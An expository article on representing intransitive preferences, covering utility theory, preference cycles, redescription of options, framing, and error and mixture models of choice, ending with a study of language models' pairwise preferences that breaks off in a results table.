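# Representing intransitive preferences in preference-based models of choice

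## Preference rankings, cycles and what it means to represent them

Models of choice in economics and decision theory usually start from preferences, which are comparisons of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Most assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Preferences that break this rule are intransitive. The clearest case is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles create a modelling problem because models usually represent preferences by giving each option a score, and no set of scores fits a cycle.

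The scores, which economists call utilities, were once thought to measure pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists before Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and took preferring X to Y to mean that X yields more of it. Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should restrict themselves to comparisons. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility became a numerical summary of it. In this sense, representing someone's preferences means supplying a mathematical object from which one can recover them.

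Theorists disagree about whether cycles should be represented this way. Fishburn's *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (1991) describes many theorists who insist on transitivity and attribute apparent cycles to faulty experiments, careless choices or poor judgment. Others think cycles can reflect reasoned comparisons and build models that allow them. Some theorists remove the cycle by redescribing the options, or treat it as noise around consistent rankings. Others model the person as comparing options feature by feature, assign numbers to pairs of options, represent the person with several rankings, or add preferences about the person's own preferences.

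### Preference relations and the three flats

A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options, which one a person prefers or whether she is indifferent between them. If she strictly prefers A to B, she does not strictly prefer B to A, but if she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between B and A. Logicians often define both strict preference and indifference in terms of a single relation, "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers A to B if she considers A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she considers each at least as good as the other. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she either strictly prefers one or is indifferent. A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting option.

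Suppose a tenant is comparing three flats, which differ in rent, size and commute.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Size | B | C | A |
| Commute | C | A | B |

She cares about the three criteria equally and finds it hard to trade one against another, so she prefers whichever flat is better on two of them. Flat A beats B on rent and commute, so she prefers A to B. Flat B beats C on rent and size, so she prefers B to C. But C beats A on size and commute, so she prefers C to A.

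Condorcet found the same pattern in voting in 1785. If each row of the table is a voter's ranking, two of the three voters favour A over B, two favour B over C and two favour C over A. Fishburn (1996), in *Preference Structures and Their Numerical Representations*, suggests that the study of cycles in decision theory may have begun with Condorcet's finding. In the tenant's case, the criteria take the place of the voters, and the cycle is in one person's preferences.

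### Why no score fits

A utility function is a rule, written u, that gives each option one number, so that the preferred of any two options has the higher number and options between which the person is indifferent have equal numbers. For the tenant it would have to satisfy

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which makes u(A) greater than itself. The mathematician Kenneth May used this contradiction in 1954 to turn the existence of utility into something that an experiment could test. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, quotes May's conclusion: "Where transitivity does not hold, the use of utility is not justified".

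The converse holds too, at least for sets of options that could be written out in a list. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, credits Georg Cantor with the theorem that a utility function represents preferences over such a set exactly when they are complete and transitive, with transitivity holding for indifference as well as strict preference. Only the order of the numbers matters. If someone prefers A to B to C, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences as well as 100, 5 and 0.

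Requiring preferences to form a ranking is a strong restriction. With three options and no ties, there are eight possible patterns of pairwise preference. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns are rankings.

On very large sets, a utility function can fail to exist even when preferences contain no cycle. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro, 2021) gives the standard example, a person who ranks the points of a square by their first coordinate and uses the second only to break ties. Each value of the first coordinate would need its own separate interval of utilities, and the number line cannot contain that many intervals without overlap. This problem cannot arise with a handful of flats.

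A one-way utility, which economists call a Richter-Peleg representation, meets a weaker requirement. If a person prefers X to Y, then u(X) must be above u(Y), but a higher number need not indicate a preference. This allows some intransitivity. In an example from Gorno and Monteiro, someone prefers A to B and B to C but has no view on how A compares with C. Her preferences are not transitive, since the preference for A over C is missing, yet the numbers 2, 1 and 0 rise with every preference she does have. If she then forms a preference for C over A, the numbers would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Fishburn reports in the 1996 survey that, on a countable set, a one-way utility exists if and only if strict preference contains no cycle. The weaker requirement therefore helps with gaps in a person's preferences but not with cycles like the tenant's.

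### Cycles, intransitive indifference and incomplete preferences

Transitivity can fail without a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, numbered from 0 to 999, each containing as many grains of sugar as its number. A drinker who likes coffee unsweetened cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 999, but she obviously prefers cup 0.

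Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, built a theory for people like this, in which utility has a just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can detect. A semiorder is a preference relation with this structure. In the simplest version, which Suzuki attributes to Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, the person prefers X to Y exactly when

u(X) > u(Y) + δ,

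where δ is a fixed positive threshold. If the utility of a cup is minus the number of grains in it, and δ is 200, the drinker is indifferent between cups 0 and 150, and between cups 150 and 300, but prefers cup 0 to cup 300. Intransitive indifference therefore still allows one number per option, provided that small differences in the numbers do not count.

Even with the threshold, a utility function cannot represent a cycle. The tenant's cycle would require u(A) > u(B) + δ, u(B) > u(C) + δ and u(C) > u(A) + δ. Adding the three inequalities and cancelling the utilities leaves 0 > 3δ, which is false for any positive threshold.

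The coffee drinker also shows why the exact definition of a one-way utility matters. Gorno and Monteiro require equal numbers for options between which a person is indifferent. She is indifferent between each cup and the next, so all thousand cups would need the same number. But she prefers cup 0 to cup 999, so cup 0 would also need a higher number. Their definition therefore excludes her preferences, as they point out. Her preferences do have a one-way utility if the numbers only have to rise with strict preference.

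Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, which differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two holidays will normally take whichever one comes with a small discount, while someone who has not managed to rank them may remain just as undecided after the discount. Sometimes more information or reflection would settle the ranking in only one way, and sometimes it could settle it in several. In other cases the options may have nothing in common on which to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

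A family of utility functions can represent many incomplete preferences if X counts as at least as good as Y only when every function ranks X at least as high as Y. This rule cannot produce a cycle, because if all the functions place A above B and B above C, they all place A above C. No flat in our example beats another on all three criteria, so a tenant who requires a flat to be better on all three has no preference between any two flats. Our tenant requires only two, so she strictly prefers one flat in every pair, and her preferences are complete but form a cycle.

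### May's classroom study

May looked for real people who choose as the invented tenant does. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) argued that utility theory cannot reflect, even approximately, the preferences people have in many economic situations. Part of the evidence came from 62 college students who chose between hypothetical marriage partners. Partner X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Partner Y was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and partner Z was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. The partners' ranks on the three attributes follow the same pattern as those of the flats. According to Moscati, the students saw the partners only in pairs, at different times, and could not answer that they were indifferent.

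Seventeen students, about 27 percent, preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Bliese quotes May's full count in *An Economic Model of Intransitivity*:

| Pattern | Students |
|---|---|
| X over Y over Z (the order of intelligence) | 21 |
| Cycle: X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X | 17 |
| Y over Z over X (the order of looks) | 12 |
| Y over X over Z | 7 |
| Z over Y over X | 4 |
| X over Z over Y | 1 |
| Z over X over Y (the order of wealth) | 0 |
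| Cycle in the other direction | 0 |

The class's majority preferences also formed a cycle. Of the 62 students, 39 preferred X to Y, 57 preferred Y to Z, and 33 preferred Z to X.

May explained the 17 cycles by the tenant's rule, with each student choosing the partner who was better on two of the three attributes. Moscati reports that other authors blamed the lack of an option to express indifference. Bliese gives a version of this objection in an undergraduate thesis, suggesting that the three partners were about equally attractive and the students picked arbitrarily. The number of cycles is consistent with this, since students who tossed a fair coin for every pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, or 15 or 16 times out of 62. But those cycles would split about evenly between the two directions, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) stress in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive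 Choice?* that all 17 ran the same way. With fair coins, the chance of all 17 doing so is about 1 in 65,000.

Noise other than fair coin flips could also produce this pattern. Suppose that every student had decided each pair separately and at random, with chances equal to the class's overall vote on that pair. The expected result is about 19 cycles in the direction May found and about one in the other, which is close to what happened. Because each student chose only once from each pair, there is no way to tell a student with a settled cycle from one who would have answered differently the next day. The study was also informal, and the choices of marriage partner were hypothetical. It does show that cyclic answers are easy to obtain when the options are good in different ways, though even here 45 of the 62 students gave answers that a utility function can represent.

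### What a representation has to achieve

Suppose the tenant's cycle is settled, and someone wants to model her. They could require at least three things of the model, and it may meet one requirement without meeting the others.

At a minimum, a model of a person's preferences should reproduce her pairwise preferences. A list can do this, even for a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But a list covering ten flats has 45 entries, whereas a utility function would need only ten numbers, and the list doesn't predict how she would compare an eleventh flat with the others. A useful model has to generate the entries from something more compact.

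The model must also predict choice from larger menus, a menu being the set of options available on one occasion. A model with a utility function predicts that the person takes the highest-scoring option on any menu. But Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that a set of three options in a cycle has no best member, since each loses to another. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, describe decision makers in this position as paralysed. A real tenant who views all three flats in one afternoon may still sign for one, but her pairwise preferences do not determine which, so the model needs an additional rule.

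One can also require the model to show the conflict that produces the cycle. The list of preferences contains nothing about rent, size or commuting, and people can have the same preferences for different reasons. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from George Schumm, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes equally attractive in the other two colours. Her preferences form the same cycle as the tenant's, but she never weighs two advantages against one.

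The difference matters when circumstances change. If the tenant starts working from home and stops caring about the commute, A ties with both B and C, winning one of the two remaining criteria against each, while B still beats C on both rent and size. Her cycle becomes one preference and two ties. Unlike a list of her old preferences, a model that contains her criteria predicts this change.

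## The view that a full description of the options removes the cycle

The proof that no utility function fits the tenant's cycle assumes that "flat A" names the same option in both comparisons where it appears. Some theorists think apparent cycles often break this assumption. In their view, the person has consistent preferences, but the observer has described her options too coarsely. A finer description removes the cycle and makes a utility function possible.

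One argument for this view is that people seldom value goods for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture. An observer who lists only the materials leaves out what she is comparing. The economist Kenneth Arrow required in 1970 that a description of the options include "everything that matters to the agent", a phrase that *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* repeats.

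An incomplete description can make sensible behaviour look cyclic. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one she leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered both apples, she politely takes the small one. If the options are just pieces of fruit, her choices form a cycle. But she also cares about what she leaves her host, so taking the big apple and leaving a small one is a different result from taking it and leaving an orange.

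The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than". Someone who measured three rods and found A longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A would check the measurements. Davidson thought observers should likewise try to interpret people's preferences as transitive. His argument gives them a reason to look for a finer description of the options, but it doesn't guarantee that the description they find is correct.

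### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome discusses a harder case in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. In Mamou's account, Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore regards staying at home in the two cases as different outcomes.

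Applying the same idea to all three options means including in each outcome the alternative that Maurice turned down.

| Choice | Outcome he prefers | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home, having turned down Rome | Rome, having turned down home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, having turned down mountaineering | Mountaineering, having turned down Rome |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering, having turned down home | Home, having turned down mountaineering |

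The three options have become six, and each appears in only one row. In a cycle, every option beats one option and loses to another. None of the six does both, so there is no cycle. A utility function can give 1 to each option Maurice prefers and 0 to the others. Many other assignments also work, since 90 of the 720 possible rankings of the six options agree with his three choices.

Mamou splits only the option of staying at home, which leaves four outcomes and just one possible ranking. Staying at home after turning down Rome ranks first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering. The scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking.

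### The emptiness objection

The method used in the six-outcome table does not depend on cowardice. It would also turn the tenant's flat A into "A, having turned down B" and "A, having turned down C", which would remove her cycle. If every cycle disappears this way, transitivity no longer rules out any behaviour. Broome asked, "Where will it all end?" Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote earlier theorists with the same worry. Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on how to interpret outcomes, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

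The economist Paul Anand formalised this worry in 1990. He proved that all intransitive behaviour can be described in a way that makes it transitive, and all transitive behaviour in a way that makes it intransitive. The table illustrates the first result. To illustrate the second, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, but A and C are described as the same option, X, she seems to prefer X to B and B to X. Anand concluded that unless observers agree in advance on what counts as one option, they can decide afterwards whether the behaviour violates transitivity. In *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (1993), he argued that rationality does not require transitive preferences.

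Full redescription also produces a poor model. It turns ten flats into 90 outcomes, each needing its own score, so the utility function is twice as long as the list of 45 preferences it was supposed to replace. An eleventh flat would add 20 outcomes, and the existing scores would not help predict any of the new choices.

Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescription saves transitivity only in a trivial sense. Transitivity restricts someone's preferences only when an outcome appears in more than one comparison, and no outcome in the table does. They would want the theory to imply the puzzling choice once someone has redescribed the options, but here it only permits that choice.

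Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescriptions are often incomplete. One example is the Allais paradox, a problem for expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The economist Maurice Allais described someone who takes a certain 100 million francs over a gamble that would probably pay at least as much but has a 1 percent chance of paying nothing. She then chooses between two other gambles, neither offering a certain prize, in a way that conflicts with her first choice under the theory. Some defenders of the theory relabel the zero prize in the first gamble as "zero with regret". But Baccelli and Mongin point out that someone prone to regret would also regret taking the 100 million if the gamble would have paid 500 million, so whether the defence works depends on how the regrets balance.

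The four-outcome version of Maurice's case has a similar gap. In Mamou's account, Maurice also enjoys looking cultured when he chooses Rome over mountaineering, which would be a reason to split Rome as well.

Redescription can still be useful if the modeller limits what goes into it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, responding to Baccelli and Mongin's criticisms, would keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function. For example, a modeller could give home a score of 3, Rome 2 and mountaineering 1, and subtract 3 from home whenever Maurice stays there to avoid something frightening. Home then beats Rome by 3 to 2, Rome beats mountaineering by 2 to 1, and mountaineering beats home by 1 to 0. If Maurice is then invited to go caving, which scores one half, the model predicts that he will go rather than stay at home. Unlike the full redescription, this model can be wrong,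 because the modeller has fixed in advance which feature of the alternatives matters.

### Broome's reply and its cost

Broome replies with a principle of individuation, which treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the appearance of cowardice gives Maurice a reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, the two are different outcomes and his preferences do not form a cycle. Otherwise the two are the same outcome, and his preferences are intransitive.

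Under this principle, the tenant's cycle seems to remain. She cares only about rent, size and commute, and these are the same for flat A whether she turned down B or C, so she has no evident reason to prefer one version of A to the other.

Broome also considers allowing any distinction between outcomes but requiring people to be indifferent unless something makes a preference rational. The result for Maurice is much the same. If the appearance of cowardice is no reason for a preference, he must be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home. But given his choices, transitivity places one of them above both Rome and mountaineering and the other below both, so he cannot be indifferent between them without violating transitivity.

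Either way, deciding whether someone is rational requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which many decision theorists hoped to avoid. Broome's essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) discusses people who follow David Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans stop there, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including intransitive ones. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. If moderate Humeans accept his restriction on redescription, they have to say that some individual preferences between outcomes are irrational. If they reject it, redescription can excuse any pattern of choices, and their view becomes the extreme one.

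Mamou thinks that moderate Humeans can escape this argument. Decision theory assesses preferences after someone has described the options, and it assumes that the description includes everything relevant. Maurice can't claim that both the three-outcome and the four-outcome descriptions are complete in this sense, but decision theory can't determine which one is. Mamou would leave that question to a separate theory of representation. This may protect decision theory from Broome's argument, but a modeller still has to choose a description before assessing Maurice. Mamou does not settle whether Humeans can accept limits on that choice.

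The philosopher James Dreier objects to Broome's principle because a possible reason may not be the person's own. Perhaps Maurice has never thought about cowardice and hasn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle. Broome's principle could still separate the two ways of staying at home, since someone could rationally prefer one to the other. Dreier would separate them only if Maurice himself has that preference. Baccelli and Mongin think Dreier's rule is the best of those they consider, although they note that it can be hard to find out whether a person distinguishes outcomes as the theorist does.

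### Preferences that no choice can show

This difficulty arises partly because a finer description creates comparisons that nobody can face. Maurice's six outcomes form 15 pairs, and only the three in the table are possible choices. For example, he can't choose between going mountaineering and staying at home having turned down Rome. If mountaineering is available and he stays at home, he has turned down mountaineering, not Rome.

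The four-outcome ranking has the same problem. It covers six pairs, and Maurice can choose between the outcomes in only three of them. Transitivity implies his preferences in the other three, but no choice between those outcomes could confirm them.

Broome calls the preferences that choices can reveal "practical preferences". In his view, moderate Humeans must allow any pattern of practical preferences, because they cannot rule out the impractical preferences that would make the pattern consistent.

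Dreier uses an impractical preference to test whether Maurice's choices are rational. He would ask Maurice to imagine comparing mountaineering with staying at home after turning down Rome. If Maurice prefers staying at home, then he chooses mountaineering in the real choice because of how refusing it would look, and Dreier would count his choices as rational. Otherwise, Dreier would count them as irrational.

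In Mamou's counterexample, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because she feels homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. In her case the option to split is Rome, and she would still prefer the mountains to staying at home having turned down Rome. She fails Dreier's test, although her reasons seem as good as Maurice's.

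Dreier could ask about other impractical comparisons. Mamou objects that people would then have to consider many imaginary choices before anyone could call them rational, and that this still would not explain why they distinguish the outcomes they do.

Real choices can provide some indirect evidence. If Maurice only wants to avoid looking like a coward, he should stay at home when nobody will learn that he turned down mountaineering. If he goes mountaineering anyway, concern for appearances can't be the whole explanation. This test doesn't work if he minds being a coward, because secrecy would not change whether he is one.

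### Frames instead of new outcomes

Broome's approach would treat two ways of staying at home as different outcomes if the difference gives Maurice a reason for a preference. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez keeps a single outcome and lets preferences depend on how a person frames it. *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (Dohrn 2024) examines this proposal and its example of Shakespeare's Macbeth. Macbeth prefers doing his duty to King Duncan to murdering him. He also prefers bravely taking the throne to backing away from his resolution. Macbeth knows that murdering Duncan and taking the throne are the same act.

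Bermúdez says that Macbeth has quasi-cyclical preferences, meaning that he prefers one outcome to another under one frame and the reverse under another. A utility function can represent his preferences over the four framed outcomes by assigning 1 to each preferred description and 0 to the others. But this doesn't remove the conflict, because Macbeth still has only two acts to choose between.

Bermúdez thinks that ordinary cycles are irrational but that quasi-cyclical preferences can be rational. He argues that some reasons have force only within a frame, and that comparing the outcomes neutrally weakens those reasons. Someone may therefore need several frames to respond properly to a complicated situation. He requires that the frames not contradict one another or depend on false beliefs.

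Dohrn accepts that it can be rational to look at a decision under several frames, but doubts that doing so produces conflicting preferences. A frame might influence which act a person prefers without becoming part of what she prefers. Macbeth kills Duncan, which suggests that he prefers to do so, and his reluctance could be a conflicting desire rather than a second preference. Bermúdez cites Macbeth's later remorse as a sign that both preferences persisted. Dohrn answers that Macbeth may have changed his preference after the murder, or his conflicting desire may have remained.

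Dohrn's main objection is that quasi-cyclical preferences cannot guide action. Bermúdez considers ordinary cycles irrational because, whatever a person chooses, she prefers something else. This is also true of Macbeth. Whether he kills Duncan or spares him, he prefers the other act under one of his frames. He could act on whichever frame is most prominent in his mind, but then his choice may depend on accident. Dohrn sees no further rational role for the conflicting preferences if Macbeth has a good reason to give one frame priority.

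Bermúdez has replied that people with quasi-cyclical preferences may not act fully consciously, deliberately and voluntarily. Dohrn thinks this makes it harder to call the preferences rational, since rationality and responsibility are closely tied to deliberate action. The reply also leaves the modelling problem unsolved, because without a rule for which frame prevails, we cannot use Macbeth's framed preferences to predict whether he will kill Duncan.

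## The view that cycles come from noise or from a mixture of consistent rankings

Another way to keep preferences transitive, without redefining the options, is to attribute cycles to variability in choice. People often choose differently when they face the same pair of options repeatedly, so a cycle could appear because someone made a mistake or wanted different things at different moments. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) distinguish this variability from inconsistent preferences and argue that researchers have often confused the two.

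A model of variable choice has to predict frequencies. Let p(A,B) be the share of occasions on which a person who must choose between A and B takes A, so p(B,A) = 1 - p(A,B). If a tenant always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, then p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 1.

### One ranking plus random error

In the simplest error model, a person has one ranking, say A over B over C, and picks the lower option by mistake with probability ε, independently on each choice. If she faces each pair once, she produces the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A when she errs only on the choice between A and C, which has probability ε(1 - ε)². The opposite cycle takes two errors and has probability ε²(1 - ε). With an error rate of 10 percent, the probabilities are 8.1 and 0.9 percent, so nine in ten cycles run in the same direction even though nobody has cyclic preferences.

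One-sided cycles like those in May's classroom therefore do not rule out error, but the simple model has trouble explaining how many there were. With a single error rate below one half, the probability of May's cycle is at most 4/27, reached at ε = 1/3, whatever rankings the students held. The model thus predicts at most about nine cycles among 62 students, but May counted 17. It can match his count only if error rates differ between pairs.

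Error rates may well differ, since people presumably make more mistakes when two options are close. The Bradley-Terry model builds this in by giving each option a score u and setting

p(A,B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

If the flats had scores of 2, 1 and 0, the tenant would choose A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C 73 percent of the time, and A over C 88 percent of the time.

If every error rate is below one half, the person chooses the higher-ranked option more than half the time. Her choices then satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if she chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026) that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a utility function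 to represent her majority choices.

Regenwetter and colleagues consider the error model reasonable for people who choose very consistently. But people often split almost evenly between two options, and we learn little about a person from a theory that treats nearly half of her choices as mistakes.

### A ranking drawn at random

The mixture model treats the variation as real changes in preference. On each occasion the person follows a transitive ranking drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and p(A,B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B.

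Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the mixture view with an invented student, Jim, who records where his adviser chooses to meet. She chooses the alumni centre over the business library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, which is beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays and across from the coffee shop on Fridays. She therefore has a consistent ranking by distance each day, although her choices across all the days form a cycle and lead Jim to doubt her rationality.

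Her three rankings have the same pattern as the rankings of the flats by rent, size and commute. A tenant who looked at only one criterion on each occasion, and used each a third of the time, would also choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Our original tenant instead combines all three criteria by a rule and always chooses A over B.

The mixture model makes predictions that a list of pairwise preferences does not. If the tenant sees all three flats at once, she takes the top one in whichever ranking she has drawn, so she chooses each flat a third of the time. If she stops caring about the commute, two rankings remain, so she always chooses B over C and picks each flat half the time in the other two pairs. This matches the one preference and two ties of the original tenant.

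The model also implies that the cycle should disappear if Jim's adviser keeps the same ranking while she answers. If she were asked about all three pairs on one Monday, she would rank the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third. Someone with stable cyclic preferences would give cyclic answers even in a single sitting.

### The limit of the mixture model

The mixture model can produce cycles only up to a certain strength, because each of the six rankings of three options agrees with one or two of the three preferences in the cycle.

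| Ranking, best to worst | A over B | B over C | C over A | Number satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| A, C, B | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| B, A, C | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| C, B, A | No | No | Yes | 1 |

No ranking satisfies all three, because that would make it a cycle. The sum of the three frequencies is the average of the last column, weighted by how often the person uses each ranking, so

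p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

Replacing p(C,A) with 1 - p(A,C) gives the triangle inequality:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) - p(A,C) ≤ 1.

The sum of the three frequencies is also at least 1, which is equivalent to p(A,C) ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C). The name comes from this form, because one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together.

If the three frequencies are equal, none can exceed 2/3. The adviser's frequencies are exactly at this limit, which only an equal mixture of the first three rankings can reach. Frequencies of 3/4 each sum to 2.25, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

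If the mixture includes cyclic preferences, the sum can exceed 2. A person who has the cycle on a share q of occasions and some ranking on the rest could reach a sum of 3q + 2(1 - q), or 2 + q. Three frequencies of 3/4 sum to 9/4, so they would require cyclic preferences at least a quarter of the time. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) develops a model of this broader kind for consumer demand and finds that British household spending data fit it but contradict a mixture of transitive preferences. The broader model rules out fewer patterns, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

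Pooling the choices of several consistent people has the same effect, as in Condorcet's voting example. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training language models, where people compare pairs of answers and developers often fit one Bradley-Terry score to each answer. No set of scores fits a cycle in which each answer is chosen over the next 2/3 of the time on average. Because pooling alone can produce such a cycle, pooled frequencies cannot show whether any individual has a cycle, or even whether any individual's ranking ever changes.

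### How the two conditions differ

Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality can disagree in both directions.

| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | Holds | Holds |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fails | Holds |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Holds | Fails |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Fails | Fails |

The second row shows the choices of Jim's adviser. The third shows those of another adviser from the same example, whose choices look much more sensible to Jim but cannot come from a mixture of rankings. At most 10 percent of her rankings place B above A, and at most 10 percent place C above B. At least 80 percent must therefore place A above B and B above C, and so A above C, but she chooses A over C only 70 percent of the time.

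An error model can fit her choices if her ranking is A, B, C and she errs 10 percent of the time between A and B, 10 percent between B and C, and 30 percent between A and C. A defender of the model would have to explain why she errs most often on the two options furthest apart in her ranking.

The conditions give different results because weak stochastic transitivity depends only on which side of one half each frequency falls. As Regenwetter and colleagues point out, this makes a frequency of 0.500001 equivalent to a frequency of 1. The triangle inequality depends on the sizes of the frequencies. With three options, it is also somewhat stricter, allowing two thirds of all possible combinations of frequencies, compared with three quarters for weak stochastic transitivity.

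A violation of weak stochastic transitivity is evidence against a single ranking with modest errors, but not against transitive preferences in general. If choices violate the triangle inequality, that is evidence against every mixture of rankings.

### More than five options

For up to five options, the triangle inequalities are sufficient as well as necessary. If every set of three options satisfies them, some mixture of rankings produces the frequencies. Five options give 20 inequalities, two for each of the ten sets of three.

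With six or more options, choice frequencies can satisfy every triangle inequality and still fit no mixture of rankings. Suppose a tenant choosing among six flats, X1, X2, X3, Y1, Y2 and Y3, always chooses a Y over an X with a different number and splits evenly on every other pair. These frequencies satisfy the triangle inequalities for every set of three flats. To fit them, every ranking in the mixture must place each Y above the Xs with different numbers. If one of these rankings places X1 above Y1, then Y2 is above X1 and Y1 is above X2, so Y2 is above X2. By the same reasoning, Y3 is above X3. Each ranking can therefore place at most one X above the Y with the same number, so p(X1,Y1), p(X2,Y2) and p(X3,Y3) can sum to at most 1, but the tenant's sum to 1.5.

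The number of extra conditions grows quickly with the number of options. In *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) knew of no complete list for more than seven options, and report that the list for eight has at least 488,602,996 entries. They avoid the list by treating a mixture as a flow through a network in which each route is a ranking. For eight options, the network can have a point for each of the 256 subsets and a link for each way of adding one more option to a subset. This requires only 1,024 inequalities, one per link, plus equations that balance the flow at each point.

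### Several rankings in language models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied the mixture idea to seven open-weight language models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which American city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair many times, in both orders and under four wordings.

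Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the answers. They used a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires p(A,C) to be at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C) when those are at least one half. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations were larger than in data simulated from a single ranking with noise. The violations persisted when wording and order were held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

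They conclude that no single ranking can explain the answers under any noise of the usual kind, which affects each item's score independently. The test does not rule out error rates that vary freely from pair to pair. Jim's second adviser would fail it too, although her majority choices follow one ranking. Chawla and colleagues call their noisy-score models "random utility models", a term that other theorists use more broadly. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) explains that, in the broad sense, random utility models of pairwise choice are the same as mixtures of rankings.

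They then fitted a model with up to five components, each with its own score for every item. For each answer, the model draws a component, then either picks an item with a fair coin toss or applies the Bradley-Terry rule to that component's scores. The table gives the effective number of components, which is 1 when one component has all the weight and 5 when five share it equally.

| Model | Sacrifice | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
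|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
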